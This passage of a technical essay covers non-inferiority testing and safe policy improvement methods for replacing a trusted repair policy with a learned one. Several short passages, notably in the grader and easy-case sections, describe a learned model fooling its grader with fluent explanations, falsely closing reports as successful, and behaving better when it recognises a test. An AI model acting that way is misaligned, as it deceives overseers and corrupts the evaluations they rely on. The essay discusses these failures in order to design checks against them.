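A monitor that is working as intended can cause the same dilution. A Simplex monitor, for example, would return some of the challenger's reports to the baseline whenever the challenger seems to be in trouble. If a monitor returns a share h of the reports, chosen at random, the observed difference is (1 − h) × D. With h = 60%, a challenger that is 10 points worse appears only 4 points worse.

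In practice the monitor will hand back mainly the hard cases. Say that 80% of reports are routine and 20% are hard, with these resolution rates:

| | Routine reports | Hard reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Challenger alone | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Challenger, with hard reports handed back | 90% | 70% (baseline's work) | 86% |

Neither of the two standard analyses of such data reveals the 10-point loss. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every report under the policy the monitor first assigned it to, which gives 86% for the challenger against 90% for the baseline, a loss of 4 points. A per-protocol analysis counts only reports that the assigned policy handled itself, so it compares the challenger's 90% on routine reports with the baseline's 90% on all reports and shows no loss.

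The intention-to-treat result is still the right one if the monitor will keep handing back the same reports after the test. The company would then be approving the combination of challenger and baseline, and the 86% measures that combination's performance. The result is misleading if the company intends to remove the monitor once the challenger has passed.

Mo and colleagues simulated a trial of short against long antibiotic treatment for pneumonia to show how far the standard analyses can mislead. Only 75% of the 800 patients received their assigned treatment, mostly because doctors preferred long courses for sicker patients. Both standard analyses found the short course non-inferior with a 10-point margin. A third analysis gave more weight to patients who followed their assignment when similar patients tended not to. It estimated that mortality was 11.4 points higher on the short course,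 with an interval from 3.2 to 19.5, so the short course failed the non-inferiority test. This correction requires a record of everything that affects both switching and the outcome, as well as some cases of each kind that did not switch. If the monitor returns every hard report, no weighting can show how the challenger would have handled those reports.

### A grader that makes mistakes

Someone or something has to judge whether each repair worked. Suppose an automatic grader recognises 75% of successful repairs as successful (its sensitivity) and 75% of failed repairs as failed (its specificity). If a policy truly resolves a share p of its reports, the share that the grader marks as resolved is

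0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

The baseline's score falls from 90% to 70%, and a challenger that truly resolves 82% scores 66%. The true loss of 8 points now looks like 4, so the challenger can pass a test with a 5-point margin.

With 1,000 reports per policy, this challenger would pass less than 0.01% of the time with a perfect grader and about 7% of the time with the error-prone grader. With the error-prone grader, its pass rate rises to 33% at 10,000 reports per policy and 92% at 50,000.

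If the grader's error rates are known and the same for both policies, the company can correct for them. The grader multiplies every difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.5 here, so the margin on the grader's scale should be 2.5 points instead of 5. With this correction, a challenger as good as the baseline would need about 5,270 reports per policy for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 565 with a perfect grader. The company would also need people to check a sample of repairs to measure the error rates.

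The correction fails if the grader treats the two policies differently. A learned model might end its reports with fluent explanations that make failed repairs look successful. If the grader accepts 40% of the challenger's failures but still accepts 25% of the baseline's, the challenger scores 68.7% and the apparent loss falls to 1.3 points.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where there are no outcomes to grade. It tests whether a classifier is less accurate on new, unlabelled data than on a labelled test set, by more than a margin fixed in advance. A second model estimates the probability that each answer is correct, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. A non-inferiority test then compares the average estimates for the two datasets. On satellite images of land use, the method was 100% accurate at detecting drops of more than 3%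 in the classifier's accuracy.

The test's assay sensitivity depends on the second model, which learns from data like the original test set. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a new kind of image, its estimated accuracy can stay high while its true accuracy falls. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee reliable estimates on new data without assumptions about how the data differ. They propose ongoing quality checks and an adjusted margin.

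### Easy cases, saturated benchmarks and recognised tests

In regions where malaria is common, many infected adults recover without effective treatment. A poor drug can therefore produce excellent results in adults but fail often in children, as Mo and colleagues note. Similarly, a poor policy can do well in a test if most of the cases are easy.

In the running example, a restart resolves 60% of reports. Assume that the baseline and the challenger both resolve all of these. Of the other 40%, the baseline must then resolve three quarters to reach 90% overall, and a challenger at 80% must resolve half. Now suppose that the company tests both policies on a collection in which a restart would resolve 90% of the reports. The baseline scores 97.5% and the challenger 95%. The loss has shrunk from 10 points to 2.5, and with 1,000 reports per policy the challenger would pass about 84% of the time.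 (The challenger still fails twice as often as the baseline, so a margin stated as a ratio of failures would hide less.)

A benchmark is saturated when good systems all score near its maximum, and it then consists almost entirely of easy cases. Scores can also level off well below the maximum. On DPG-Bench, full external judging improved one of Chen and Pan's image generators by less than one point, to about 86, so a non-inferiority test there could hardly distinguish the full method from no training.

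Harder test cases solve this problem and can also reduce the number of reports needed. For studies of therapeutic equivalence, the European Medicines Agency allows sponsors to choose a patient group in which differences are easier to detect. The company could test only on reports that a restart fails to resolve. Because these make up 40% of all reports, a 5-point loss overall corresponds to 12.5 points among them. The baseline resolves 75% of them, so an equally good challenger would need about 190 reports per policy, rather than 565, for an 80% chance of passing. The company would still have to check that the challenger does not fail at easy repairs that a restart would have completed.

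A further problem is that some learned models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model that behaves better in tests can match the baseline on every test case and still do worse in service. Neither harder cases nor a perfect grader would reveal this, because the model did perform well in the test. The company can make tests harder to recognise by drawing cases from current reports and keeping the format, tools and timing the same as in normal operation, but it cannot be sure that it has removed every clue.

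### Adding the null policy as a third arm

The most direct check is to include the null policy in the comparison. A drug trial of this kind has three groups, or arms: the new drug, the established drug and placebo. If the established drug beats placebo by about as much as in earlier trials, the trial could detect at least that difference.

The placebo group can be smaller than the others. Suppose the company sends 1,000 reports to each policy and gives another 100 only a restart. The baseline's lead over the restart should be about 30 points, with an interval from 20 to 40. The lead would be only about 15 points with the error-prone grader described above, and 7.5 on the collection of easy reports. Either result would be a sign that the comparison was also understating the challenger's loss.

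Withholding an effective treatment can be unethical. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, object to migraine prevention trials that leave patients on placebo for 12 to 24 weeks, now that effective drugs exist. They accept that migraine trials without placebo can lack assay sensitivity, because many patients improve on placebo and the amount of improvement varies. As a compromise, they propose a three-arm trial with a short placebo period and clear rules for switching patients to effective treatment.

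E10 describes how to do this without diluting the comparison, by counting the need to switch as a failure. The company could return a report to the engineers' rules if a restart has not resolved it within an hour, and record it as a failure of the restart even if the rules then succeed. Of 100 reports, the restart would fail on about 40, and the rules would later resolve about 30 of those. The main drawback would be an hour's delay. This design gives little information about long-term results, such as whether a repair lasts. Where doing nothing for an hour could injure someone, the company should not use a null arm.

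Even where the third arm is safe to run, detecting a 30-point difference between the baseline and a restart does not prove that the comparison could detect a 5-point difference between the baseline and the challenger.

### A deliberately weakened policy

Tests of side effects offer a way to check for smaller differences. A trial that finds no harm is convincing only if it would have detected any harm that existed. E10 therefore says that such a trial should ordinarily include a treatment known to cause the side effect.

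Heart-rhythm studies apply this rule. Some drugs can cause a dangerous heart rhythm by lengthening the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram. ICH's *E14 Questions and Answers* (2012), guidance from a body that harmonises drug rules across countries, says that regulators should accept a negative result only if the study also detected the effect of a drug known to change the interval. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *TQT Study Assay Sensitivity*, a study must be able to detect an increase of about 5 milliseconds, but the usual control drug, moxifloxacin, typically causes an increase of 10 or more. Detecting moxifloxacin's effect does not by itself prove that the study could detect one half as large.

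By analogy, the company could add a version of the baseline that is worse by exactly the margin. If this version sends a random one in six reports to a restart, it loses one sixth of the rules' 30-point advantage and resolves 85% of reports.

The test should show that the weakened policy is worse than the baseline, with the whole interval below zero. Failing the non-inferiority test is not enough, because almost every policy fails it when there are very few reports. The company needs about 680 reports for each of the two policies to have an 80% chance of showing that the weakened one is worse.

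Even then, the grader could be missing half of every loss. The weakened policy would appear 2.5 points worse instead of 5, and it takes more than 5,000 reports per policy to tell the two apart. The null arm can reveal the same problem with fewer reports. If the company knows that the baseline's true lead over a restart is 30 points, about 160 reports each are enough to detect that the measured lead is only 15.

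Testing with a weakened policy also covers only one kind of failure. Random restarts fail in ways that a grader can easily recognise, whereas a learned model may produce repairs that only look right. The company should include the kinds of failure it fears from the challenger, such as closed reports that falsely describe a successful repair. It can do this with records of past failures rather than real machines.

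### Checks when there are only two arms

When a null arm is impossible, the European Medicines Agency asks sponsors to compare the new trial with earlier trials of the established drug. Sponsors should examine how well patients on that drug did and how much their results varied, whether the two sets of patients were similar, how often patients departed from the protocol, and how much data is missing. The protocol has to describe these checks in advance. If the established drug performs differently from what the designers assumed, the margin may no longer be appropriate.

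For the fault reports, the company would check whether the baseline still resolves about 90%, whether the mix of machines and faults has changed, how often the monitor handed reports back, and how many reports have no recorded outcome. The table shows how various flaws in the comparison would affect the measurements on average if the challenger truly resolves 80%.

| Fault in the comparison | Challenger's apparent loss (truly 10 points) | Baseline's rate (normally 90%) | Baseline's lead over a restart (normally 30 points) | Weakened policy's loss (normally 5 points) |
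|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader with 75% sensitivity and specificity | 5 | 70% | 15 | 2.5 |
| A restart would resolve 90% of the test cases | 2.5 | 97.5% | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| Monitor hands back 60% of the challenger's reports at random | 4 | 90% | 30 | 5 |
| Grader accepts half of the challenger's failures and is otherwise perfect | 0 | 90% | 30 | 5 |
| Challenger recognises the test and resolves 90% there | 0 | 90% | 30 | 5 |

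A general fault in the grader or the test cases changes all the measurements. A fault that affects only the challenger leaves the baseline, the restart and the weakened policy looking normal, so it needs its own check. If the monitor hands back reports, counting them reveals the fault. People can catch a grader that the challenger has misled by re-examining a random sample of the challenger's apparent successes. In the table's example, one in nine of these would be a failure. No comparable check exists for a model that recognises the test.

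A normal success rate for the baseline is weaker evidence of assay sensitivity than it seems, because easy test cases can raise the rate while grader errors lower it. Suppose the baseline truly resolves 97.5% of the easy test cases, and the grader rejects 8% of successful repairs and accepts 25% of failed ones. The baseline then scores 90.3%, almost exactly its normal rate, but the challenger's 10-point loss appears as 1.7 points.

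### Waymo and the missing control group

Some comparisons have no simultaneous control group. Waymo's comparison of its driverless taxis with human drivers is a prominent case. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

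Human drivers are the baseline here, but nobody assigned trips at random to a human or a Waymo car. E10 calls such a comparison group an external control and warns that it may differ from the test group in ways that affect the result. Human drivers may travel on different roads, at different hours or in different weather, and they may report a smaller share of their crashes.

The size of the difference matters more than usual in such a comparison. Waymo's crash rate is 0.18 times the human rate, so the human figure would have to be about 5.6 times too high for the true rates to be equal. If it were 50% too high, Waymo's cars would still have 73% fewer injury crashes. A claim that the cars were at most 5% worse than people would be much more fragile, because a small mismatch between the groups could change the result.

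An average can still hide problems in particular conditions. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include these events.

Even if such events did cause crashes, the average might hardly change. Suppose closures and police stops account for one in a thousand miles, and the cars have ten times as many injury crashes as human drivers on those miles and 0.18 times as many elsewhere. If the human crash rate is the same everywhere, the overall reduction falls from 82% to 81%. A monitor would have to test such conditions separately, with enough cases of each.

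The ban applied only to freeways, although Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars were still running on city streets a week after the ban. In the terms used for the fault reports, California returned control to the baseline where the challenger had caused concern and left the challenger in place elsewhere.

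## Testing the challenger on the baseline's records

In the comparisons so far, the challenger handles reports, so a bad challenger breaks real machines while the company finds out how bad it is. The company may prefer to start with its records of the baseline's work. Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy's work to estimate how another policy would perform, so it risks no failed repairs. But it only works if the baseline sometimes did what the challenger would do, and it can need enormous amounts of data when a single report takes many actions. The records also still contain any mistakes the grader made.

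### What safe policy improvement promises

Safe policy improvement (SPI) methods take a set of records and return either a new policy or the baseline. Whichever policy comes back, the guarantee is that

V(challenger) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ

The slack ζ is the largest shortfall that the guarantee allows, much like a non-inferiority margin, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger shortfall. If the baseline resolves 90% of fault reports, ζ is 5 points and δ is 0.05, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning a policy that resolves less than 85%. This probability reflects chance variation in the records, because the policies' true averages are fixed.

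A method that always returns the baseline satisfies this guarantee, so researchers also report how often a method finds a real improvement.

### Reweighting the records

Handling a report may take several actions. At each step the policy observes a state (such as the error log), chooses an action (a repair) and receives a reward, such as 1 if the machine works again. The sequence of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. Its return R is the sum of the rewards, often with later ones discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward at the third step is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81. V(π) is then the average return under policy π.

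In this first example, each report takes one action. The baseline chooses at random between reinstalling the software and resetting it, with probability 0.5 each. Reinstalling works 95% of the time and resetting works 85% of the time, so the baseline resolves 90% of reports overall. The challenger would reinstall with probability 0.9 and reset with probability 0.1.

The records contain too few reinstalls to represent the challenger, and too many resets. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each record a weight, the challenger's probability of the recorded action divided by the baseline's. A reinstall gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a reset gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If 1,000 records contain 475 successes in 500 reinstalls and 425 in 500 resets, the estimate for the challenger is

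(475 × 1.8 + 425 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 94%

This is exactly what the challenger would achieve, 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 85.

The calculation requires the baseline's probabilities, so the company has to log or estimate them. The baseline's choice must also not depend on anything that affects the outcome but is missing from the records. If technicians chose a reinstall for the machines that looked worst without recording why, reinstalling would appear less effective than it is, and reweighting the records would not correct the error.

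For a longer trajectory, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = [π_challenger(a₁|s₁) / π_baseline(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_challenger(a_T|s_T) / π_baseline(a_T|s_T)]

The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the machine responds to each repair, but that part is the same under both policies and cancels out of the weight. The company therefore doesn't need a model of its machines. It multiplies each return by the trajectory's weight and averages the results.

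### Why long trajectories are a problem

The weights average 1, but their spread grows with every step. In the example, the average squared weight for one step is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

If the same probabilities apply independently at each of 20 steps, the average squared weight is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000. The table shows how this affects an estimate from 10,000 trajectories. To isolate the effect of the weights, every trajectory has a return of 1, so the correct answer is 100%.

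| Steps per trajectory | Average squared weight | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 11.9 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 141 | 12 points |
| 20 | about 20,000 | 141 points |

At 20 steps the estimate is too unreliable to use, because almost none of the baseline's records resemble what the challenger would do. The challenger would usually choose its preferred action at least 16 times out of 20. The baseline chooses that action as often in only 0.6% of trajectories, and on average those trajectories carry 96% of the total weight. In about 82% of such datasets, no trajectory contains the action 19 or 20 times, and the estimate then averages 61% instead of 100%. In the rest, the estimate is usually far too high.

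A challenger that stays closer to the baseline has smaller weights. If the challenger's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the average squared weight is 1.04 per step and only about 2.2 over 20 steps. Old records are therefore much more useful for testing small changes than large ones.

### High-Confidence Policy Improvement

An estimate of the challenger's performance may be too high by chance, so it does not justify an override on its own. Thomas and colleagues require a lower confidence bound on that performance to reach a floor that the user sets. With the floor at V(baseline) − ζ, their method gives the SPI guarantee.

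The method searches for a candidate policy on one set of trajectories and tests it on another, because a search can pick a policy that did well only by chance. If 20 bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and a learning algorithm may compare thousands of policies. The policy that looks best will therefore tend to look better than it is. Trajectories that weren't used in the search don't have this bias, so the safety test on them has an error rate of δ however many policies the search compared.

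During the search, the algorithm also predicts the lower bound each policy would get in the test, given the number of trajectories set aside for it. It then picks the policy with the best estimated performance among those it predicts will pass. This avoids policies that might be excellent but differ so much from the baseline that the test could never confirm their quality.

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the bound. The most cautious is a concentration inequality, a formula that holds for any distribution of returns between 0 and 1. It builds on earlier work in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). The formula first caps every weighted return at some value c, so that a single huge weight cannot dominate. Capping can only lower the average, so it cannot make the bound too high. If m is the average of the capped values, s their standard deviation and n the number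 of trajectories, the bound is

m − s × √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

A t-test gives a higher bound by assuming that the average follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the data 2,000 times. Both can exceed the promised error rate in small samples, so Thomas and colleagues call methods that use them "semi-safe".

Suppose all 1,000 one-action records are test data, with δ = 0.05 and c = 1.8, the largest possible value. The estimate is 94%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The concentration inequality gives a lower bound of 85.4%, and the t-test gives 89.7%. Both bounds are above 85%, so the challenger passes either test if the company allows a slack of 5 points. Neither bound reaches 90%, so with no slack the company would keep the baseline, even though the challenger is 4 points better.

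Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world, on Mountain Car (a standard simulation of an underpowered car on a hill) and on an advertising problem built from a large company's data. On Mountain Car, the method with the concentration inequality never changed the policy when given 50 trajectories, but it produced an improvement with 900. A version that limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy needed only 400 to produce an improvement. With δ at 5%, the method wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of Mountain Car trials and in none on the other two problems. This low error rate suggests that the tests were stricter than necessary.

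Running the method repeatedly brings further gains, because each accepted policy produces records that are more relevant to the next candidate, but each round also adds a chance of error. The original paper put the probability of at least one bad acceptance over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. For ten rounds with δ = 5%, the correction raises the limit from 10% to 50%.

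The floor has the same weakness as the self-driving system's rule described earlier. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the initial policy's performance and ignored the uncertainty in that estimate. A challenger that is worse than the baseline can therefore pass with probability greater than δ. The method also assumes that the future resembles the period the records come from, similar to the constancy assumption in drug trials.

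### Getting more out of the same records

*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) made the safety test more powerful for a common kind of policy that treats everyone whose score is above a cutoff. It directly estimates the difference in performance between the new cutoff and the old one, so the result includes the uncertainty about the baseline. People who would be treated the same under both cutoffs contribute nothing to this difference and add no noise to the estimate.

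The larger change is that Cho and colleagues first predict each outcome with a regression model, then apply the weights only to the prediction errors. Plain importance sampling multiplies the whole outcome by the weight, so an ordinary successful reinstall counts as 1.8. If the weights are right, a poor prediction adds noise but does not bias the result. In the one-action example, perfect predictions of the two success rates would cut the standard error from 2.6 points to 0.9 and raise the t-test's lower bound from 89.7% to 92.5%, enough to show that the challenger beats a baseline known to resolve 90%.

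Cho and colleagues also test several cutoffs at once, because a single cutoff chosen using a fifth of the data is often poor. Testing more cutoffs requires a stricter threshold for each test. But policies with neighbouring cutoffs treat mostly the same people, so their estimates are correlated and the threshold needs less tightening than for unrelated tests.

With an error rate of 5%, their methods found an improvement more than twice as often as the t-test version of High-Confidence Policy Improvement on two synthetic datasets, and about 50% more often on data from a French experiment with 33,797 job seekers. The experiment compared publicly and privately run counselling, and the policy assigned people by age. The synthetic results somewhat overstate the new methods' advantage because the regression model had the correct form, which is not guaranteed in practice.

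The concentration-inequality version found no improvement, although at least half of the candidate cutoffs were better than the baseline. This result is weaker than it looks, because Cho and colleagues replaced the original inequality, which might have done better, with a simpler one that ignores how variable the data are. On the French data, a cutoff needed an estimated gain of almost 10 percentage points in re-employment to pass under their formula.

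They also built a dataset on which no cutoff could beat the baseline. Picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, without a safety test, led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. All the methods with a safety test stayed below their promised error rates. The paper gives the sample size as 2,000 in one place and 12,000 in another, so it is hard to tell how little data is enough. The new methods' guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds exactly only as the amount of data grows without limit.

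Sawarni and colleagues instead change the candidate. Their algorithm finds a set of policies that perform almost equally well on the training data, and uses the baseline in some of the cases where these policies disagree. A bonus for abstaining controls how often it does so. The algorithm tries five bonuses, from zero upwards, and returns the first policy that passes a test on held-out data. Since it may run up to five tests, each is allowed an error rate of 1% instead of 5%.

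Abstaining makes an improvement easier to detect when the cases it removes offer little gain, which is plausible where several good policies disagree. If the challenger instead gives up four fifths of its overrides at random, the noise in the comparison falls by roughly half but the gain falls by four fifths, so the improvement becomes harder to detect.

Across more than 2,000 simulation repetitions, the algorithm kept its error rate at or below 5%. But each setting had only 100 repetitions, and a method with a true error rate of 5% would typically make from 1 to 10 mistakes in 100, so the results for single settings are rough. With at least 1,000 records, the algorithm found improvements more often than High-Confidence Policy Improvement. With 500 or fewer, skipping abstention and testing the policy that looked best in training worked better. The method covers a single choice between two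 actions, and both actions must have a reasonable chance of appearing in the records for every kind of case.

### When the baseline never tried the challenger's action

Many trusted policies don't meet that condition, because they are fixed rules. The engineers' repair rules would normally prescribe the same repair whenever the same fault appears. If the challenger would do something else, the records contain no example of it.

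Importance sampling then fails. For an action that the baseline never takes, the weight in the formula is 0/0. Setting it to zero assumes that the untried repair always fails. If the challenger departs from the rules on 30% of reports, its estimated resolution rate cannot exceed 70%, however good it is, and it will never pass against a baseline that resolves 90%. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* shows that searching for the best policy in this way generally returns the baseline. Keeping the baseline is safe, but more data will never lead to a change.

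Letting a model predict the missing outcomes is riskier. In a simulation in the same appendix, a fixed rule took one action for scores from 0 to 4 and another for scores from 5 to 9. A flexible model fitted the recorded outcomes and predicted the unrecorded ones. The policy that looked best according to this model was much worse than the baseline.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2025) also extrapolates, but it judges each policy by its worst case. The user states how quickly outcomes can change between similar cases, which limits how good or bad an untried action can be. The method then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value within those limits.

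Suppose the engineers' rules reset a machine that logs up to 4 errors and reinstall its software if it logs 5 or more. Resets resolve 92% of reports with 4 errors, and reinstalls resolve 87% of those with 5 or 6. If the success rate of resets falls by at most 3 percentage points for each additional error, a reset would resolve at least 89% of reports with 5 errors, which is better than reinstalling, but might resolve only 86% of those with 6. The safe change is therefore to reset machines with up to 5 errors. If the rate could fall by 6 points per error, a reset might resolve only 86% of reports with 5 errors, so the company would keep the old rule.

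The argument for safety is short. The records show how the baseline performs, so its worst-case value is its true value. The new policy has the highest worst-case value, so this is at least V(baseline), and its true value can only be higher:

V(baseline) = V_worst(baseline) ≤ V_worst(new) ≤ V(new)

With a finite number of records, Ben-Michael and colleagues replace the observed averages with confidence bands. The guarantee then holds with a stated probability, up to a slack that shrinks as data accumulate. It still depends on the assumption about how fast outcomes can change, which can't be checked from the records for actions the baseline never took.

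### A risk score for judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a risk assessment that American judges see when they decide whether to release someone before trial. The assessment flags arrestees for the risk of a new violent offence if they have at least four points, which they receive for factors such as a current violent charge or earlier convictions. Because the rule has no exceptions, there is no record of what would happen if an arrestee with five points went unflagged.

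An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), analyses 1,891 cases from a field experiment. If a new violent offence was counted as less than about 11 times as bad as an unnecessary flag, the method raised the threshold from four points to six, so fewer people would be flagged. This result used a confidence level of 80%, which is a less strict test than the usual 95%. Above that ratio, the method kept the existing threshold, because the data could not rule out a small increase in violence, and even a small increase would outweigh the benefit of fewer flags. The ratio is a value judgement, like the choice of M2 in a drug trial.

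The researchers also tried to improve the points themselves. Some changes were safe when the model assumed that the risk factors simply add up. But factors may also interact, so that a pending charge, for example, matters more for someone with earlier convictions. When the model allowed interactions between pairs of factors, no change was safe at any reasonable confidence level if an offence was counted as worse than a flag.

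In the appendix, a test for interactions gave no evidence of them among people without the flag (p = 0.75) and some evidence among people with it (p = 0.067). Neither result justifies the simpler model, because the safety of the new points depends on there being no interactions, and a high p-value doesn't show that there are none.

A flag is also only advice to the judge, who makes the decision. When Ben-Michael and colleagues penalized cash bail decisions rather than flags, they found no new scoring rule that was safely better. The assessment had little overall effect on judges or arrestees, which left too much uncertainty about what a different rule would do.

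### Making the baseline slightly random

The fault-report company has a simpler option, at least where a wrong repair is only a nuisance. It can have the baseline try an alternative repair on a random 5% of suitable reports and log the probability of each choice. If the alternative is 10 points worse, this lowers the resolution rate across all suitable reports by half a point. The company can then estimate how the alternative performs from the results instead of guessing.

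Evidence accumulates slowly because a thousand reports contain only about 50 trials of the alternative, each with a weight of 20 if the challenger would always choose it. If each report needs five actions in a row and the challenger departs from the rules at every step, a report matching all five of its choices would appear about once in 3.2 million.

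## Overriding only where the evidence suffices

Even if the baseline tries alternative repairs at random, the records will cover some faults much better than others. A common fault may soon have hundreds of trials of each repair, while a fault that appears once a month has almost none. The company can let the challenger choose repairs where records are plentiful and leave the other cases to the engineers' rules, without waiting for enough data on the rarest fault.

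### SPIBB: keep the baseline where records are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes draw the line by counting. Their method, SPIBB for short, comes from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. It starts from a threshold N and works as follows:

1. Count how often each action appears in the records for each state. A state and an action together form a pair.
2. For every pair with fewer than N records, keep the baseline's probability of taking that action.
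3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N records.
4. Recompute the values and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing, since a better choice at a later step can alter the value of an earlier one.

Suppose each fault report allows at most two repairs, so the two states are the first attempt and the second attempt after the first fails. The company has records of 100 reports and sets N to 10.

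| State | Repair | Baseline's probability | Records | Successes | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Reset | 50% | 50 | 35 | 0% |
| First attempt | Reinstall | 45% | 45 | 36 | 95% |
| First attempt | Roll back the last update | 5% | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| Second attempt | Reset | 50% | 12 | 6 | 0% |
| Second attempt | Reinstall | 50% | 12 | 8 | 100% |

At the second attempt both repairs have 12 records, so SPIBB gives all the probability to the better one, reinstalling, which works 67% of the time. At the first attempt, a reset resolves 70% of reports immediately and another 20% through the second attempt, or 90% in total. Reinstalling first resolves 93.3% by the same calculation, so SPIBB moves the reset's 50% probability to reinstalling. Rolling back looks perfect, but it keeps its old 5% probability because it has only five records. The estimated resolution rate rises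 from 90% to 93.7%.

An algorithm without the threshold would always roll back first. But a repair that works only 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding five times out of five. If that happened here and the other estimates are right, always rolling back first would resolve 86.7% of reports, compared with 89.2% for the baseline and 93% for SPIBB's policy.

The baseline never rolls back at the second attempt, so the new policy doesn't either. For the same reason, SPIBB cannot improve a fixed rule from that rule's own records.

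A variant of the method may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but never raise it. If all five rollbacks had failed, the variant would stop rolling back, while the original would continue in 5% of cases. Laroche and colleagues could not prove a safety guarantee for the variant, although it was usually safer in their experiments. The original has an advantage for a company that keeps collecting data, because it continues to try the rare action and so adds to the records of it.

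### What the guarantee costs

The original method has an SPI guarantee. For S states, K actions and a discount factor γ, the slack ζ is

ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2 × S × K × 2^S / δ)] − G

V_max is the largest possible magnitude of a policy's value. G is the new policy's estimated gain over the baseline, which is 3.7 points in the example. The first part of the formula is an error term, and only a larger N can shrink it. If the error term is smaller than G, ζ is negative and the formula guarantees an actual improvement.

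For a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9, values between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 14.3 and the fraction in front is 40. The error term is therefore 40 × √(28.6/N).

| Records required per pair (N) | Error term |
|---|---|
| 10 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.68 |
| 18.3 million | 0.05 |

On this scale, a policy can be worse than another by at most 2, so an error term above 2 guarantees nothing unless the estimated gain offsets the excess. Reducing the error term to 2 takes about 11,400 records per pair. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 18.3 million per pair, or over 730 million in total if the challenger is to choose freely among all 40 pairs.

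The formula requires such a large N because it allows for the worst combination of errors across all the pairs, and because errors can accumulate over many steps. It still handles long sequences better than importance sampling. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95, which roughly doubles the number of steps that matter, quadruples the required N. In the earlier importance-weight example, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplied the average squared weight by 141.

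Other researchers have since tightened the formula. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) give the best bound they know of, which grows much more slowly with the number of states. It reduces the requirement only from about 18 million records per pair to 11 million for the 10-state problem, but from about 900 million to 22 million with 1,000 states. Even the reduced requirements are far beyond what the fault-report company could collect.

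### How researchers choose N instead

In practice, researchers choose the threshold N by hand. Laroche and colleagues mostly used values from 5 to 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a follow-up paper, used 10 because it seemed the best compromise. With a threshold of 10, the error term in the 10-state problem is 68, so the evidence that such a threshold is safe comes entirely from experiments.

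That evidence is fairly good. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting of their smaller problems, trained a policy on each dataset and averaged the results of the worst 1%. One problem was a 5 × 5 grid in which moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the datasets contained only one or two examples, and a lucky one was enough to mislead the algorithm. The worst 1% of SPIBB's policies did at least as well as the baseline on average, except with the smallest datasets and a low N.

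Further experiments used randomly generated problems with 50 states. When the baseline was already close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods stayed reasonably safe in the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was poor, SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets, and ordinary reinforcement learning did better.

Counting is difficult when states never repeat exactly, as with the position and speed of a helicopter. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues therefore counted similar cases. Each recorded use of the same action added at most 1 to the count, and less the further its state was from the current one. With no threshold, the neural network did much worse than the baseline. Thresholds of 8 or more improved even the average of the worst 10% of runs. The company could count similar error logs in the same way, but it would then depend on its measure of similarity, which may miss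 a one-line difference that changes which repair is safe.

The company can't check N = 10 by repeating its own history 100,000 times. It could reasonably use SPIBB to propose a policy, then test that policy on records SPIBB has not used or in a live non-inferiority trial. The test then provides the guarantee, and a badly chosen N leads to a failed test rather than thousands of failed repairs. SPIBB's caution also makes the test easier by limiting the importance weights, which can't exceed (0.95/0.45) × (1/0.5) = 4.2 in the two-repair example.

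### Sharing records between similar cases

Many of the counts in a large problem measure the same thing. A reset may work equally often on two machine models because both contain the same component. Engelen and colleagues let the user declare which pairs have the same probabilities, without having to know their values. The method then adds those pairs' records together. If one model has six recorded resets and the other has five, the total of 11 puts both above a threshold of 10.

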